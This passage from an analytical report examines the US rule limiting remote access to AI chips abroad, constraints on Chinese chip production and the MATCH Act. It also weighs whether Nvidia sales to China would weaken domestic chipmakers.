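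BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale questions whether the act lets BIS control computing capacity, since BIS had long told companies that providing it was outside its regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to add this power. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS would seem to have had little need for the bill if it already had the power.

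The government can reply that section 744.24 mostly controls chips rather than services. An exporter needs a licence for a shipment because of how the buyer will use it, and BIS has restricted sales for Chinese supercomputers on the same basis since 2022. A bill can also confirm a power an agency already has.

This reply works for chips that have not yet left the seller. It is much weaker for chips that a foreign company installed years ago, because BIS has to treat a new customer's login as a "transfer" of hardware that stays in the same rack with the same owner. The 90-day requirement depends most on that argument, so it is the part a court would be most likely to reject.

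A legal challenge may not help Chinese customers much, even if it succeeds. Data-centre operators need Nvidia's next generation of chips, and BIS clearly has the power to refuse licences to export those chips to Malaysia or Singapore. Few operators will want to sue the agency that decides whether they get new equipment. Congress could also settle the matter by passing the bill.

### Small contracts and hidden owners

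A Chinese company could stay within the limit by renting from many separate operators. Ten unlinked data centres could each provide 757 H200s, or 7,570 in total, more than three times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. This arrangement would suit inference much better than training, which depends on fast links between chips. If the operators connected their sites to make training practical, the sites would probably count as linked data centres.

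Small contracts cannot replace the whole trade, because it would take about 1,320 unlinked data centres, each at the limit, to provide the one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rented in 2026.

Lawyers also describe the limit slightly differently. WilmerHale counts the total access that all covered companies receive at a site, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power that goes to a single company. If each customer had its own limit, one data centre could serve dozens of Chinese start-ups without a licence. WilmerHale's reading fits the rule's purpose better, but BIS could settle the question when it responds to public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

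Hidden ownership is a more serious weakness, because a customer could sign through a new Singapore company whose records do not show its Chinese owners. BIS expects the checks to catch corporate restructurings and spin-offs, but BIS itself licensed H200 sales to New Matrix, whose address was an empty office. A neocloud in Jakarta is unlikely to investigate its customers more thoroughly than BIS did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators' existing contracts may not entitle them to the information they need.

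Two other kinds of computing power are outside the rule. Section 744.24 does not cover renting from a data centre in the United States, according to the National Law Review's article on the toaster, because the data centre has not exported its chips. A Chinese company could in principle rent 10,000 H200s in Texas, although an American operator might well refuse such a customer now. The rule also counts only controlled chips. Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 workstation card is exempt from 3A090, so a foreign operator could apparently rent any number of these cards to Chinese companies.

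### Who will check

BIS depends mainly on chip sellers to enforce the rule, and sellers lose money when they turn a customer away. But they face a penalty if they ignore a warning sign, and Nvidia has a stronger reason to be careful after the Megaspeed affair.

Inspectors can check for smuggling by counting servers, but a count does not show whether someone in China is renting the chips remotely. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is meant to show where a chip is, but it does not identify who rents it. To find that out, investigators would need customer accounts, payments and network records, and companies outside the United States hold most of those.

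BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status in its export control system. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their imports of AI processors and their electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would help investigators find missing servers but would not identify remote users.

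The rule may also increase smuggling. An operator that loses its Chinese customers still has its servers and the loans that paid for them, and traders in Shenzhen are asking five to six times the American price for a B300 server. Operators had much less reason to risk smuggling when they could lawfully rent computing power to Chinese customers.

### Early effects on operators and lenders

The rule affected new projects within days, although existing operators had until February to comply. In the week of the announcement, The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot had ended its Indonesian contract, citing two people with knowledge of it.

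Bankers paused work on a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, according to The Straits Times. At the Earthmade price, the loan would pay for about 13,700 H100s, eighteen times the new limit. A Maybank strategist told the newspaper that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. The suspensions may be temporary, since sellers need time to learn what BIS expects. Lenders will probably be slower to return, because a loan that takes years to repay is risky when the customer might lose access in February.

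### Early effects on Chinese AI developers

Z.ai, the start-up also known as Zhipu, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing unnamed sources, that American companies' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, first delayed the model. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule threatened a further delay.

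Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model about every six months, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that if Moonshot lost all overseas access, the interval could stretch to a year or longer and K4 might not appear until mid-2027. This is the worst case, since Moonshot may keep some capacity through licences or small contracts. It was still trying to rent in Europe after the rule took effect, and it planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

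Kyle Chan of Brookings told Lin that the two American measures affect different stages of training. Safeguards against distillation slow post-training, which refines an existing model, while limits on remote access slow pretraining, which builds a new model's basic abilities and needs far more computing power. The remote access rule should therefore mainly hurt the flagship models due in 2027, and Chinese companies could keep releasing improved versions of older models in the meantime.

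The larger companies warned publicly. On 18 November, Tencent warned of delays to a future version of its Hunyuan model. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres. Both statements came in the week of the announcement, before either company could know whether its suppliers would get licences.

Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Lin that Alibaba and Moonshot depend more on foreign data centres than their rivals do. Moonshot is the more vulnerable of the two because it would have to rent from competitors such as Alibaba, which has its own data centres in China and designs its own chips.

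### How much more segregated the market becomes

The Institute for Progress had projected that China would have 8.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, including 2.8 million abroad. The table shows how much would remain if Chinese companies lost some or all of the rented computing power and found no replacement.

| Rented computing power at the end of 2027 | Rented (H100-equivalents) | Total (H100-equivalents) | Change from the projection |
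|---|---|---|---|
| Projection before the rule | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | – |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 1 million | 7 million | −20% |
| Ends completely | 0 | 6 million | −32% |

Even if every existing contract survived, the lost growth would be 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Matching that in calculating speed alone would take about 2.4 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. At the CloudMatrix price of about 147,000 yuan per chip, they would cost around 350 billion yuan, roughly the forecast size of China's entire AI chip market in 2026. Domestic makers cannot supply nearly that many soon, and the same rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign foundries.

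Domestic chipmakers are therefore likely to benefit first from higher prices and longer order books. Large Chinese companies mostly avoid smuggled hardware, so renting abroad was often their real alternative to buying domestic chips, and it limited what they would pay for them. Without that option, a developer has to weigh the price of domestic chips against the cost of releasing its next model months late.

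Washington could reverse much of this without changing the rule if BIS licensed the largest existing data centres before 17 February 2027. Most of the rented computing power would then stay available, and Chinese companies would again have an alternative to domestic chips. Licensing decisions are confidential, so an investor may have to infer them from whether Moonshot finds a new cluster, whether the ByteDance loan goes ahead and whether server makers resume deliveries to Southeast Asia.

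## Whether Chinese factories can fill the gap

Chinese internet companies have started to move money from Nvidia to domestic chipmakers, which will test how much those chipmakers can supply. Unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may shift up to half of its Nvidia budget. Half of 30 billion yuan would buy about 100,000 Huawei chips at the CloudMatrix price of about 147,000 yuan per chip, or 7 per cent of Huawei's expected 2026 output. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes.

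According to the sources, domestic production probably can't keep up, and Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment is likely to slow. One forecast has Tencent spending less in 2027 than in 2026. Chinese companies will therefore probably not spend all the money they divert from Nvidia.

An AI chip goes through several stages of production, and American or allied controls limit most of them.

| Step | What limits a Chinese chip | Control behind the limit |
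|---|---|---|
| Design | It must suit SMIC's process and the memory available | Entity List and foundry rules |
| Wafers made in China | Less dense transistors, few advanced lines | Dutch and American limits on chipmaking equipment |
| Wafers made abroad | No advanced orders without a licence | Foundry rules of January 2025 and November 2026 |
| Yield | Only about 40 per cent of chips work | The same equipment limits |
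| Memory | Little high-bandwidth memory | Rule of December 2024 |
| Packaging | Large packages fail more often | Few direct controls inside China |
| System | More chips, cables and electricity | None |
| Software | CANN is less mature than CUDA | None |

### Wafers from SMIC

Foundries use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on wafers with light. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch government has barred their sale to China since 2019. In 2023 it also restricted sales of the best machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, an older technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

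SMIC therefore prints its finest patterns with DUV machines, exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. Chipmakers label each process generation in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser transistors. SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, belongs to the 7 nm class and fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030.

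SMIC's factories ran at 97.3 per cent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7 per cent in the second, according to World Journal's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*. That figure covers all of SMIC's production lines. Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, points out in UDN's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元* that most of SMIC's output uses processes of 28 nm or older. He attributes its recent growth mainly to power-management chips and to sales to industrial customers and carmakers.

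Rising prices and the waits of more than a year mentioned earlier are better evidence of a shortage of AI chips. The price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of its sister chip, the 950DT, by 60 per cent and blamed a component shortage.

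SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the prevailing industry view is that a severe capacity shortage will begin in 2027 and last until the middle or second half of 2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. He added that chips for computing might stay scarce after that.

### Wafers from TSMC and Samsung

Huawei got around SMIC's limits for a time with chips from TSMC, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a part made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC then stopped accepting Chinese orders for chips of 7 nm or below, according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Suspends Advanced Chip Orders For China Customers*.

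Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denies any dealings with Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) estimates that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies, or single pieces of silicon, enough for roughly 1.4 million Ascend 910C chips at two dies each. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up this stock in 2026.

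Other Chinese designers kept some legal access through the transistor-count check in the January 2025 foundry rule until BIS closed that route to them in November 2026. The rule's presumption covers logic chips made at 16 or 14 nm or below that meet the transistor criteria, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule*.

TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains an American licence, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Affected designers can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips, but without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said it would comply with the rule but did not confirm the details. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7 nm process until the rule took effect.

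Samsung also suspended some deliveries, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, which relays a Financial Times report. Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit, Kunlun, though the report does not show that either has lost shipments. If they lose shipments, they will have to compete with Huawei for production capacity at SMIC.

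### Why so many chips fail

A single defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. A simple model of yield, the share of dies that work, is:

**Yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)**

Epoch AI uses this relationship to estimate that if 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre AI chip dies would work at the same defect density. The table uses that defect density for Huawei's AI chips, which each contain two dies.

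| Chip | Area of each die (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 665 | about 80 | 18% | 7 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | about 143 | 35% | 25 |

The result for the 950 is close to the 40 per cent yield that industry insiders reported to Hindustan Times for advanced chips made with DUV machines. The usual yield is about 80 per cent, so SMIC has to process roughly twice as many wafers for the same number of chips. The calculation also explains why Huawei used smaller dies in its newest chip. A wafer of 950s provides about two and a half times as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs would if SMIC made them, even though each 950 has weaker specifications.

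### Memory

BIS restricted HBM in a December 2024 package that included the rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, which Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes. The control covers stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which includes every generation of HBM on sale. It applies to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea as well as to American suppliers.

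Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in the last few months before the control took effect, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI matched each type of memory to the Huawei chips that could use it and arrived at this production for 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory that is slower than HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
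| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI inferred the smuggling figures from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls them highly speculative. The total is better supported because it matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's main memory maker, to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But the stockpile will be gone by then, and other Chinese designers will want a larger share of CXMT's output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make chips worth about one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM, hardly more than the 880,000 it expects for 2026. To grow much faster, Huawei will need continued smuggling or more chips with slower memory.

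Not everyone agrees that memory is the main constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that shortages of advanced manufacturing capacity would hold back domestic chips from 2026 to 2028, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. If each wafer yields 25 working chips and a fifth of those are lost in packaging, Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 4,500 wafers a month. Morgan Stanley estimates China's total 2025 capacity for chips of 12 nm and below at about 8,000 wafers a month, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI*. Every 10 million phone processors would take another 2,600 wafers a month at the same yield.

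Huawei's 950s therefore use a large part of the advanced lines, and both memory and wafer supply are close to limiting production. Memory limits the 950DT, while the 950PR depends more on SMIC. If CXMT solves the memory problem, Huawei will soon run short of wafers.

### Packaging

Packaging, which joins the logic dies and memory into one device, is a relative strength for China. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and American controls do not cover many of the machines used for packaging.

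Huawei has brought forward the Ascend 960DT to the first quarter of 2027 and says each generation will offer roughly double the computing power of the last, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same SMIC process as the 950, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package. Each 960 would then use about twice as much wafer area as a 950. Forecasts that count chips will make Huawei's growth look faster than forecasts that count wafers.

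### Domestic chips against the H200

| Chip | TPP | Share of H200's TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Share of H200's bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 100% | 4.8 | 100% |
| Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 76% | 3.2 | 67% |
| Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 51% | 4.0 | 83% |
| Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 51% | 1.6 | 33% |

The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C, but it is faster at work done in the 8-bit number format that developers increasingly use. It can do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The 910C has no hardware for that format and has to do the same work with 16-bit numbers, at 752 trillion operations a second.

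Huawei gave the two 950 models different jobs because of the memory shortage. The 950PR processes a user's question, which takes a lot of calculation but little memory traffic. The 950DT, which uses the scarce HBM, generates the answer, a task that depends most on memory bandwidth.

Cambricon's chips trail the H200 by more than the 910C does, according to Counterpoint Research's *Can NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China's AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan?* (2025). T-Head's chip has 96 gigabytes of HBM2E, one generation older than the H100's memory, according to specifications that Chinese state television showed in September 2025. That probably limits its memory bandwidth to less than 3 terabytes a second. Tom's Hardware describes the 950PR as the only Chinese-made AI processor that supports the 8-bit format, which would put Cambricon and T-Head at a further disadvantage with newer models.

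Each company also has its own software. Cambricon builds its software around its own instruction set, so developers' work for Huawei's CANN does not carry over. CANN has more than four million developers, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*, but it remains much smaller than CUDA.

Software can change performance more than hardware does. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack generated 1,920 tokens per chip each second with one program and 9,228 with another. It also reports that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek has since adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips, which helps with inference but is weaker evidence that the chips can handle training. Huawei's 950 chip uses the same programming style as Nvidia's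 CUDA, which should make it easier to move code from Nvidia's chips.

### Making up for weak chips with numbers

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks so that they can work as one system. Nvidia's comparable rack links 72 chips.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | 72 Nvidia B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Total TPP | 4.6 million | 3.9 million |
| Total memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1,229 | 576 |
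| Link speed per chip (gigabytes a second) | 400 | 900 |

The Huawei system has about 19 per cent more computing speed and twice the memory bandwidth, but it needs more than five times as many chips. Each chip also exchanges data with the others at less than half the speed, so the advantage shrinks when the chips must communicate constantly.

Huawei's CloudMatrix costs about $8 million. Nine ordinary servers holding 72 B300s would cost about $5 million at the American price in April 2026, so Huawei's buyers pay more for the same calculating speed. But Chinese companies can get the B300 only from smugglers, so the H200 is a fairer comparison. Matching a CloudMatrix's TPP takes about 292 H200s, which would cost $7.9 million at $27,000 each, not counting servers and cables. Huawei's price is therefore competitive with that of the best Nvidia chip Washington has been willing to license.

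Electricity is a larger disadvantage. A CloudMatrix draws roughly 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as Nvidia's first 72-chip Blackwell rack and more than twice as much per unit of computing speed. Over four years at 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about 12 million yuan, or a fifth of the purchase price. Beijing's subsidy of up to half the energy bill would cover much of the difference, and China can build power stations more easily than advanced chip production lines.

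The number of chips is the harder limit. ServerNews reports that Huawei has put into service more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs, the hardware behind CloudMatrix. Those systems contain at least 384,000 chips, nearly half of what Huawei made in 2025. Its next system will connect 8,192 chips, but Epoch AI doubts that Huawei can give that many chips full-speed links to one another, so performance will depend on how well software keeps related work on neighbouring chips.

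### How many chips China will make

Forecasts for 2026 vary widely. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports one from J.P. Morgan and SemiAnalysis, and Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* gives one from the market researcher TrendForce. CFR deliberately used generous figures to show that Huawei would still trail Nvidia.

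| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 300,000 Huawei chips | – | No extra HBM from smugglers or CXMT |
| J.P. Morgan and SemiAnalysis, in 3DTested | Over 1 million from Huawei and Cambricon | – | Production goes to plan |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million Huawei chips | – | Huawei uses every source of memory |
| CFR | 2 million Huawei chips | 4 million Huawei chips | Very aggressive growth in capacity |
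| TrendForce, in Global Times | 5 million high-end chips | – | Rapid growth in domestic capacity |
| Morgan Stanley, in VnEconomy | – | 20,000 wafers a month | All chips at 12 nm or below |

The SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimates differ less than they appear to. Epoch AI counts 320,000 chips with HBM made in China or smuggled during 2026, close to the SemiAnalysis total. The rest of Epoch AI's 1.5 million comes from leftover stock and from the 950PR, which doesn't use HBM.

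TrendForce's figure of 5 million probably covers a wider range of chips. Chinese companies shipped about 1.6 million AI accelerators in 2025, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, and the 83 per cent growth TrendForce expects would bring that to only about 3 million.

Huawei's own target of shipping 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 also looks demanding. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 shipped in the first half of the year, Global Times reports, so Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half.

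Morgan Stanley's forecast of 20,000 wafers a month in 2027 gives a rough ceiling on supply. If half of those wafers went to AI chips like the 950, SMIC and its rivals could supply about 2.4 million chips, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents, provided that memory makers kept up. The generous CFR case, at the 950's level of performance, would supply about 2 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress had projected that the computing power available to Chinese companies would grow by 4.2 million H100-equivalents in 2027, and that about 65 per cent of the total would still use American-designed chips. Domestic chips could therefore cover between about a quarter and half of that growth.

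The projection also understates demand, because it counts the computing power Chinese companies were likely to get rather than the amount they wanted. In December 2025 they ordered more than 2 million H200s, with over twice the computing power that Huawei expected to produce in 2026.

### The forecast of 90 per cent

TrendForce expects domestic suppliers to take nearly 90 per cent of high-end AI chip sales in China in 2026. They can reach that share while leaving most demand unmet, because officials keep Nvidia out. In December 2025 TrendForce had forecast about 50 per cent for the same year, so the estimate changes a great deal with policy.

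IDC's figures are hard to reconcile with TrendForce's. Nvidia still had 34 per cent of the data-centre market in the first half of 2026, with 678,000 accelerators. Domestic makers could reach 90 per cent for the full year only if the market more than doubled in the second half and foreign suppliers sold almost nothing. IDC is probably counting weaker chips, such as workstation cards, that TrendForce leaves out.

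Morgan Stanley expects China to meet 76 per cent of its own demand for AI chips by 2030, according to VnEconomy, or 86 per cent, according to The AI Track. Neither report supports a figure of 90 per cent by 2028.

The 2030 forecasts depend on how fast factories expand. Morgan Stanley expects 42,000 advanced wafers a month in 2028 and 50,000 in 2030, with yields of about 50 per cent. Chinese chipmakers plan to reach more than 500,000 a month by 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in UDN's account of Huawei's plans. The chipmakers may be including older processes, since their figure for 2025 is 30,000 a month and Morgan Stanley's is 8,000. That would explain only part of the tenfold difference in 2030. Morgan Stanley's forecast is the safer basis for valuing a chipmaker, because the chipmakers' plan assumes they can get the machines they need.

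### When Nvidia's chips would start to displace domestic ones

Extra Nvidia chips take sales from domestic makers only when domestic output and Nvidia supply together exceed demand:

**Domestic sales lost = domestic output + Nvidia supply − demand** (or zero, if the result is negative)

Suppose Chinese demand is 4.2 million H100-equivalents a year, Nvidia already supplies 1 million through all channels, and Beijing then releases the 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong. Suppose also that buyers prefer Nvidia. All figures in the table are in H100-equivalents.

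| Domestic output | New computing power from the H200s | Domestic sales they replace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 600,000 | 0 |
| 3 million | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 4 million | 0 | 600,000 |

The first row resembles 2027. Under Morgan Stanley's wafer forecast and the same assumptions as before, domestic output could reach about 2.5 million by 2028, close to the point where more Nvidia supply would take orders from Chinese makers. Demand will probably grow too, which would postpone that point. Prices would fall before then, as in the earlier example of a company with limited factory capacity.

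An investor who expects Chinese chip output to grow quickly has more reason to worry about Nvidia's return, because the growth that would justify a chipmaker's share price would also end the shortage that protects its sales.

### The MATCH Act

Congress may prevent much of that expansion by passing the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by foreign companies as well as American ones. Current rules don't restrict all allied suppliers equally. American controls cover some etching machines from Lam Research, for example, but not the equivalents from its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron.

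The bill would first give Washington 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to persuade allied governments to adopt comparable limits. If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign equipment on its own. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that the limits would cover a wider range of ASML's DUV machines. They would also cover repairs, software updates and technical support at designated Chinese factories, with a policy of refusing licences.

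A ban on new machines would mainly stop growth. Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines, by one estimate in Hindustan Times, more than double the number at the end of 2023. A ban on servicing could reduce existing output, because chipmakers rely on ASML's engineers to keep production running and improve performance. SMIC is especially vulnerable because it uses its machines harder than their designers intended.

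Opponents of the MATCH Act argue that it would backfire. It would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and sales to China help pay for toolmakers' research. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers raised their share of China's equipment market from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, and a ban would give them more customers. China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which carmakers and electronics companies everywhere use.

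The argument about Chinese substitutes is stronger for other equipment than for lithography. Shanghai Micro Electronics, the leading Chinese maker of lithography machines, showed a model of a new "dry" machine in November 2026. Dry machines print coarser patterns than the immersion machines that SMIC uses for AI chips. Analysts cited by UDN think China needs at least ten years to catch up with current EUV machines. The bill might therefore speed up Chinese toolmaking but still hold back Chinese AI chips for most of the period that matters to today's investors.

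Supporters want Congress to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which almost always passes. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was working to stop the bill. If the president signed it in late December, allies would have until about late May 2027 to act, or late August with the full extension. Chinese foundries would have a strong reason to stock up on machines before the deadline, as memory buyers did with memory in late 2024.

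The act would prolong the shortage that lets domestic chipmakers sell everything they make at high prices, but it would also limit how many chips they can sell. Established companies with guaranteed production capacity at SMIC could still do well. A newer designer such as Moore Threads, whose share price depends on investors expecting its sales to grow many times over, would have trouble getting enough wafers to achieve that growth.

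## Whether selling Nvidia chips would weaken Chinese chipmakers

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that American export controls help Huawei by keeping its strongest competitor out of China. In remarks he prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, he warned that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected market where it could expand its scale, technologies and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). If Washington eased the controls in response, Chinese chipmakers would lose much of their protection.

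Huang compares AI chips with 5G mobile networks, where he thinks America gave up its lead. According to Brookings, the United States cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019 because it feared Huawei would build the world's 5G networks. Huawei responded by developing its own chips, and in September 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC.

Commerce Department officials made a similar case for the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said in January that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Brookings describes the aim as making Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia's second-best chips so that they would not bother to develop their own.

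The argument has four premises:

1. Nvidia's sales in China replace sales of domestic chips.
2. Domestic makers improve more slowly when they lose those sales.
3. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips stay tied to Nvidia's software.
4. These effects are worth more to the United States than the computing power it hands over.

The Commerce Department's version also works only if the chip is better than anything Huawei sells but well behind the best American products. The H20 was too weak, since Huawei's Ascend 910C calculates five times as fast. The H200 qualifies for now, although the Ascend 950DT already has 83 per cent as much memory bandwidth. To keep the policy working, Washington would have to approve a stronger chip every few years.

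### Do Nvidia's sales replace domestic ones?

The research firm IDC's figures on AI accelerator shipments in China give this premise some support. Baptista and Pan report the figures for the first half of 2026 in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Applying IDC's growth rates to them gives rough totals for a year earlier.

| AI accelerators shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
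|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 1.21 million | 678,000 |
| All other suppliers | about 0.69 million | 1.33 million |
| Total | about 1.9 million | 2.01 million |

Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips, and other suppliers shipped about 640,000 more. Nine of the eleven Chinese makers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, because demand for AI was rising. The figures don't adjust for differences in chip performance, and IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it included.

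The figures show what happened when Nvidia's supply fell, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen if it rose again, because Chinese chip factories are now at full capacity. When Huawei cannot meet its orders, an H200 sold to Tencent adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei.

Supporters of sales can reply that competition forces chipmakers to lower their prices even when they lose no orders. In the invented example earlier in this reference, cheaper Nvidia chips halved a domestic maker's profit without reducing the number of chips it sold. A company with half the profit can pay for fewer new designs. Beijing could make up the lost profit, though, since it was considering up to $70 billion of incentives for its chip industry.

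Whether Chinese chip factories have spare capacity also affects how much computing power China gains from Nvidia sales. An H200 that replaces domestic chips hardly changes China's total, but if domestic makers are already selling everything they produce, China gains the H200's full power. Selling therefore suits Washington best when Chinese factories have spare capacity, because it then hurts Huawei most and adds least to China's computing power. If Beijing is rationing Nvidia chips, it will approve them mainly during shortages, when selling suits Washington least.

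### How much would lost sales slow learning?

The learning estimates by Goldberg and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Suppose Beijing admitted 200,000 H200s, the reported upper limit for 2026, and each replaced two Ascend 950s, which together have about the same TPP. Huawei would then make 1.1 million AI chips that year instead of 1.5 million. It made about a million in the previous two years, so its total experience would be 2.1 million chips instead of 2.5 million.

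The economists' preferred estimate is that costs fall 22 per cent with each doubling of experience. On that estimate, Huawei's unit cost would end the year 6 to 7 per cent higher; on their lowest estimate, it would end about 1 per cent higher. In the invented example, where a chip costs 60,000 yuan to make, the larger increase is about 4,000 yuan, while competition from Nvidia lowered the chip's price by 30,000 yuan. Nvidia's sales would therefore hurt domestic makers much more by lowering prices than by reducing their experience.

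Protection can still help a weaker company catch up over a longer period. Brookings gives the example of payment cards. In the early 2000s, Chinese authorities refused to license Visa and Mastercard for domestic payments, although their networks were better than that of the local company, China UnionPay. China lost a World Trade Organization case in 2012 but did not license Mastercard until 2020. Brookings judges that UnionPay had fully caught up with both companies by then.

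The card example supports Huang's fear of protected markets, but Beijing kept Visa out without any US restrictions, and it could keep Nvidia out too, however freely Washington licenses its chips. Unlike UnionPay, Huawei needs machines that foreign governments refuse to sell, and these limits on chipmaking equipment slow it down whether or not Nvidia competes for its customers.

Export controls may also give Chinese companies a reason to innovate. Liu and colleagues found that patents rose after the 2007 American rule, which supports Huang's side, although most of the firms they studied used the controlled goods rather than competing with their makers. Resuming sales now might not reverse the effect, since companies that have already paid to adapt their software to Ascend chips have less to gain from returning to Nvidia.

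### Would developers stay tied to Nvidia?

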